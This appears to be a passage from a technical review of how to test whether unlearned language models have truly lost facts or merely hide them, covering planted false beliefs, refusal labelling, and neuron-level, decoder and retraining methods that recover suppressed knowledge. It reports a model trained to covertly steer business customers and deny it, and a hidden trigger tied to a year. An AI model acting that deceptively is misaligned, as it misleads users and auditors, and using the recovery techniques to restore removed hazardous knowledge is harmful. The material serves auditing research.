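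A wrong answer can also be something the model has learned to treat as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on tens of thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F. The model then used the claim in related tasks and, if the claim was plausible, usually kept to it even when told to distrust its recent training. When the researchers only put the claim in the prompt, the model often dropped it when challenged. If a developer had trained a model on documents saying that Varga was born in Riga, "Riga" would not be a lie, and the model would probably give matching answers about her school or her first language. But such beliefs are not always consistent. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors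 in a text.

A model's beliefs can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with other users. Their probe classified almost all the denials to business customers as lies, but the same denials to other users as honest. A tester who asked only as an ordinary user could miss what the model withholds from someone else.

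### Labelling the replies

Studies define refusal differently, so their refusal rates are hard to compare. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) use a judge model with a list of 12 kinds of refusal, including open refusals, vague replies, pretended ignorance, nonsense and misinformation. They replaced searches for stock phrases with this judge because current models often avoid a question without saying so. The list suits their aim of finding every reply that avoids the question. However, a reply that denies a documented event counts as a refusal in their study and as a false claim in Casademunt and colleagues' study.

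The form of a model's reply can also change with the language of the question. Liu and colleagues found that models that refused openly in other languages tended to deflect in Chinese. A tester who counts only open refusals would think the model less restrictive in Chinese.

Refusals should be labeled separately from wrong answers even when nobody suspects the model of hiding anything. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 62.9% of one set of trivia questions and a Qwen model only 1.7%. A probe trained to detect "wrong or refused" answers in the Llama model may therefore partly detect refusals rather than errors. The remedy in that study was to retest the probe on attempted answers only and to train a separate probe for refusals.

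Comparing a model's refusals with its errors can help show whether it lacks an answer or is withholding it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. A high value means that the model mostly refuses questions it doesn't know the answer to. If a model refuses many questions that it answers correctly in another format, it is probably withholding the answers.

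The results for the smaller Qwen model show the problem with merging the labels. Writing the first words of the model's reply for it cut refusals from 18% to 9%, but false claims rose slightly, from 45% to 48%, so removing a refusal did not always produce a true answer. Having the model write as the user cut false claims to 15% and refusals almost to zero, but the share of facts it mentioned also fell, from 14% to 9%, because its replies were very short and contained almost no information.

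These models also need different baselines for residual recovery. No earlier version of a model with an invented secret knew the fact without denying it, because the same training taught both the secret and the denial. The model before that training is the reference model, and a copy with the secret in its prompt can provide the upper limit. For the user's gender, guessing gives 50%. With an upper limit of 100%, writing the first words of the reply recovered (95.5 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 91%, of the possible gain over guessing.

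GPT-4.1 mini provides the upper limit for the censored models, but there is no lower limit from a model of similar ability that never saw the facts. With an honesty score of 63, the method closed 39% of the gap between the default and the uncensored model, though some of that improvement may come from guessing.

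## What it means to pass direct questions and fail leading ones

The models in the previous section withheld facts because someone had trained them to. After unlearning, a tester doesn't know what the training did to a fact and has to infer it from the scores. In the invented example, 72 of the 200 facts leaked only under leading context. If Elin Varga's birthplace is one of them, the treated model doesn't name Tartu when asked the direct or paraphrased question, but does when the prompt mentions her Estonian schoolteachers. At least five explanations fit this result.

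| Explanation | What happens to "Tartu" | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer | The model computes it after the direct question, and later layers push it down | Read the middle layers during the direct question, then undo the push |
| Damaged route | The usual path to the answer fails, but another works | Compare the middle layers under the direct and the leading question |
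| Always hard to reach | The original model needed the hint too | Ask the original model the direct question |
| Rebuilt answer | The model infers it from facts it still has | Ask for facts that nothing else implies |
| Guess | The cue leaves few cities to choose from | Give a reference model the same cue |

If the answer is blocked, the route to it is damaged, or the fact was always hard to reach, the weights still store the answer, Tartu. A model that has lost the fact can still rebuild the answer or guess it. Different explanations may hold for different facts in the same model, so the tester has to classify each fact separately. The reference models and false cues described earlier account for guesses.

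### Facts that the original model already struggled to recall

The main reason not to treat the pattern as a sign of concealment is that untreated models also fail to recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that even the strongest untreated models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning. At that rate, 52 to 68 of 200 facts would look hidden in an untreated model, not far from the 72 in the invented example. A single direct question would give a lower number, because Calderon and colleagues used a stricter test of recall.

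A developer can check this with the original model. In the invented example, it missed 20 of the 200 direct questions. Even if all 20 are among the 72 facts, the original model could recall the other 52 without help, so the treatment must have changed something about them. The reference model got 40 facts right under leading context, and if all 40 are among those 52, guessing could account for them. That leaves at least 12 facts that neither guessing nor the original model's own gaps can explain. A tester who has the results for each fact can remove exactly the facts that the original model missed or the reference model got right, and will usually have far more than 12 left.

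An outside auditor often has no original model. The best substitute is a set of control facts of the same kind, such as the birthplaces of other botanists who are about as obscure as Varga. In an invented example, the model names the right city for 55% of the controls when asked directly and 70% with a hint, compared with 4% and 48% for the suspect facts. The hint adds 15 points for the controls and 44 for the suspect facts, a larger gain than ordinary difficulty would explain. Matching the controls is hard because nobody outside the company knows how often each birthplace appeared in the training text, or in how many wordings.

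Evidence from inside a model needs the same comparison with the original model. *Inside-Out* used probes to find hidden knowledge in untreated models, so a probe that finds Tartu in a treated model is evidence of concealment only if the original model used to state it.

### Answers rebuilt from the facts that remain

A model may also answer "Tartu" by inference. If unlearning removed Varga's birthplace but left the facts that she went to school in Tartu and that her father ran a pharmacy there, a mention of schoolteachers might be enough for the model to infer her birthplace from those facts.

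*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) includes an example of how a model fills such a gap. When the researchers intervened on the neurons (individual units of an MLP) involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, removing a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

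The model had lost access to the answer and gave one that fitted the remaining clues. For Varga, the answer that fits the clues may well be correct, in which case the tester would record a leak.

A reference model corrects for such inferences only if it holds the same remaining facts as the treated model. TOFU's reference model was never trained on anything about the forgotten authors, so it has nothing to infer from. If an unlearning method leaves half of a model's facts about an author, the model can infer some of the rest, and residual recovery will count those inferences as recall. Developers who filter training data have a similar problem. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an online post, warns that it may be very hard to remove enough text to stop a large model from guessing the forbidden facts without harming related abilities.

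The tester can separate inference from recall by choosing facts that differ in how easily they can be inferred from the rest of a biography. Varga's nationality can be inferred from almost any other fact about her, but the day of the month on which she was born can't. If the model gets only the inferable facts right when given a hint, it is probably inferring them, but if it gets the arbitrary ones right about as often, it is recalling them. Switching off a model's written reasoning is a weaker test, because Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall facts that need no inference.

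### Answers that the model computes and then blocks

When an answer is blocked, the model still works out Tartu from the direct question, but its later layers lower the city's score before the output. A cue can then help by raising the score enough to offset this reduction. If this explanation is right, a tester should be able to detect Tartu in the middle layers while the model processes the direct question, and undoing a small change to the model should restore the answer.

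In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap looked for such traces in 23 public versions of models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Several of the models did little better than chance on the standard test, in which the model picks a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

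That count alone doesn't show how much the 14 models remembered. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, and the wording of the options can raise this considerably, as O'Brien and colleagues showed. The questions an original model gets right probably also include a disproportionate number that are easy to guess. A reference model's score on the same questions would show how much of the majority was recall.

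Shone and Dunlap's interventions are better evidence. In models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to resist later tampering), the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear near the end. Neurons that respond to all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active with TAR, according to the Chinese report by 凤凰网. In some of the treated models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring random neurons had almost no effect. In the experiments on recall, a single fact usually depended on dozens or hundreds of neurons, so the few dozen restored neurons could hardly have contained the missing knowledge and had probably been obstructing it.

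*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar pattern after several widely used unlearning methods. The neurons that support the supposedly forgotten answer keep their influence, while other neurons, which the paper calls "spurious unlearning neurons", emerge and push against that answer. The paper's own method, Ssiuu, limits the growth of this opposing influence, so that training has to weaken the support for the answer instead.

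In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), who developed leak@k, used another technique to look for answers inside treated models. A language model's decoder is its last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The researchers attached a copy of the treated model's decoder to each layer and trained each copy to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested on the other 20%.

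One test question asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. A Llama model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. On TOFU, almost all the treated models leaked more through these decoders than in their replies. On MUSE-News, the models reproduced almost none of the news articles word for word, but the decoders recovered substantial parts of them. For the biology questions in WMDP, earlier researchers had tested RMU with simple probes that choose between the four options and found little knowledge left. The free-text decoders found much more, and RMU leaked more than NPO or SimNPO, although it had done better than either on the multiple-choice test.

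The decoders may also have learned some of the facts they recovered during training. On TOFU, a random split would give the decoder other facts about the same authors, and Feng and colleagues found that training on some questions can improve answers to others. The stag party is also easy to date without the article, since the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005. The experiments lack a control decoder, trained in the same way on a model that never saw the forget set. Only a difference between the two decoders' results would be evidence of hidden facts.

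Reisizadeh and colleagues also show mathematically how a model could hide information from its output completely. A model converts the scores V of its tokens into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = exp(Vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. If "Tartu" has a score of 2 and "Riga" a score of 1, and there are no other tokens, Tartu's probability is 73%. With scores of 7 and 6, it is still 73%. Now suppose that unlearning leaves the trace of the fact in a direction of the activations that raises all scores equally. The trace is then invisible in the output, however strong it is. Their theorem makes this precise with two bounds:

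information in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

information in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) ÷ τ²)

Here μ is the strength of the signal along that direction for each possible answer, and N(μ), its entropy power, measures how spread out those strengths are. The noise has variance τ², and ε measures how unevenly the direction affects the scores of different tokens. Only the first bound contains ε, so the output can reveal nothing while the activations still distinguish the answers. The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, but not that unlearning methods cause it.

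### Damaged and jammed routes

If unlearning damaged the route from the direct question to the answer, the unlearned model's middle layers should show signs of Tartu after the leading question but not after the direct one. Testing this requires running a decoder or probe on those layers after both questions.

Questions that combine several facts are a natural way to look for other routes. A *multi-hop question* describes something instead of naming it, so the model must work out what is meant before answering. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared "Who wrote *The Shining*?" with a question about the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. To generate such questions automatically, they asked the original Llama model about a person from RWKU and recorded its answers as linked facts. They then followed the links to write questions that needed one,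 two or three facts. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 unlearning methods, in percent.

| | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Treated models | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 20 | 28 | 40 |

The treated models did better on the longer questions, although these were harder for the original model. Replacing names in the two-fact questions with aliases added 2.4 points, while having the model solve them step by step made almost no difference.

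Some of the rise could be due to guessing. In the examples, the answer is the person the model should have forgotten, so this report would call them reversed questions. A longer description of a horror novel may also make Stephen King easier to guess for a model that has forgotten who wrote it, and the study has no reference model to compare against.

Shah, Huang and colleagues then used PatchScopes, which translates a model's activations into words, to see where the model identified each answer. For the direct question, the model identified King mostly in the middle layers. For the two-fact question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the dominant pathway, which direct questions use, but often leaves the pathways that longer questions use intact.

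The paper is right to call this a "candidate explanation", because the analysis used the model before unlearning. It shows where the two kinds of question differ, but not what unlearning damaged. Layers 12 to 32 also include the middle layers, where the model retrieves the answer to the direct question, so damage there could affect answers to both kinds of question. Repeating the analysis on a model that, after unlearning, fails the direct question and passes the longer one would show whether the explanation is correct. Shone and Dunlap's finding that models recall facts through several paths supports the general idea.

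A route to the knowledge can also be intact but blocked. Shone and Dunlap found that the unlearning methods with the best results on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. In models treated this way, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text as before unlearning but stayed weakly active on other text. The extra activity disrupts the computation before the model reaches an answer.

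Cybersecurity questions also shifted the activations of treated models in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only this direction from models treated with K-FADE or CUT, the share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a single direction adds no information about any individual answer, so this meets Feng and colleagues' demand that a test inject as little information as possible. If the count of 14 used the same measure, it left out these models, which started below half but still held most of the facts.

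If words on a topic trigger a jam, a question that avoids those words should still get the answer, and a hint that contains more of them may work worse than no hint. This fits Kim and colleagues' study, in which RMU suppressed the answers almost only when the questions named the forgotten authors. A tester who suspects a jam should therefore try cues that avoid the subject's usual vocabulary.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

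Suppose a tester gives the treated model some of the forgotten facts again, by further training, and then asks about different ones. If the other facts return, and the model could not have worked them out from the first group, they must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* It works as follows:

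1. Build a set of facts in which knowing some doesn't help with guessing the others.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the treated model on one part of the set.
4. Test it on the rest.

Accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. None of the unlearning methods had removed a significant share of the information. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), a later paper on unlearning, calls this definitive proof that the facts were not removed. That seems fair for the facts and methods tested, as long as the facts used in the retraining are independent of those left out.

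Retraining is a stronger test for hidden knowledge than a leading context because it contains no hint about the facts in the final test. However, it doesn't show how the facts were hidden, since further training can remove a block on them as well as repair a route to them. Facts that don't return might still have been recovered with more training.

It is important to keep the two groups of facts separate. Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained models on a small part of the MUSE-News forget set for 75 steps and then tested them on that forget set. The table shows the models' scores for reproducing articles word for word and answering questions about them. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains a model to resist decoders like those described above.

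| Model | Word for word: before | After retraining | Questions: before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After retraining, the GradDiff and SimNPO models reproduced the articles better than the original model did. A model can't recover more than it once held, so some of this must be new learning, perhaps because the test included the articles used for retraining. Scores on questions rose much less, and all stayed below the original model's. PARS resisted retraining best, though by less than the paper states. The paper reports that PARS reduced word-for-word recall by 61% compared with SAM, a method built to resist retraining, but the scores it lists (26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM) give a reduction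 of 35%.

Retraining a reference model in the same way would distinguish new learning from recovery. If the treated model learns the facts much faster than the reference model, it had a head start. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this head start to the small changes that most unlearning methods make to the weights. The structure that supported the knowledge is still there, so retraining only has to reconnect it to the output.

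Retraining can bring back hidden knowledge even when the new training doesn't involve the forgotten facts. *Erase or Hide?* found that this could happen after ordinary training in following instructions and after retraining on private data. A company that adapts a downloaded model for customer service might therefore unintentionally restore facts that the developer had reported as unlearned.

### Passing all three modes

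In the invented example, 96 of the 200 facts passed in every mode. That isn't enough to record them as removed, because prompt tests have cleared unlearning methods that other tests then called into question. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reworded the biology questions in WMDP and, in another test, put filler text in Hindi before them. Models unlearned with ELM leaked knowledge under these prompts, while those unlearned with RMU and TAR held up. Yet Shone and Dunlap found that after TAR, among other methods, models still seemed to compute the answer and suppress it late. The two studies used different subjects, biology and cybersecurity, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that surviving rewordings and added text is poor evidence about what the layers contain.

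The experiments behind the LessWrong post show that a model can behave as if it lacks an ability while its weights still retain some of it. Researchers took a model trained on both the data to keep and the data to forget, and trained it to imitate an "oracle" that had seen only the data to keep. The two then behaved almost identically, but when the researchers retrained both on the forgotten ability, the imitator learned it much faster. The imitator would have passed almost any prompt test that compared its answers with the oracle's.

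An auditor with access to a model's weights can find behaviour that doesn't show up in its replies. In a blind test by Shone and Dunlap, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to work out what further training had taught each of 58 models. It succeeded in 40% of attempts when it could see only the models' replies, 61% when it could also steer each model along the direction that training had changed most, and 75% when it also had readings from individual neurons. One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the replies, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. Those readings came from comparing each model with its version before the extra training, and an outside auditor of a commercial system will rarely have that earlier version.
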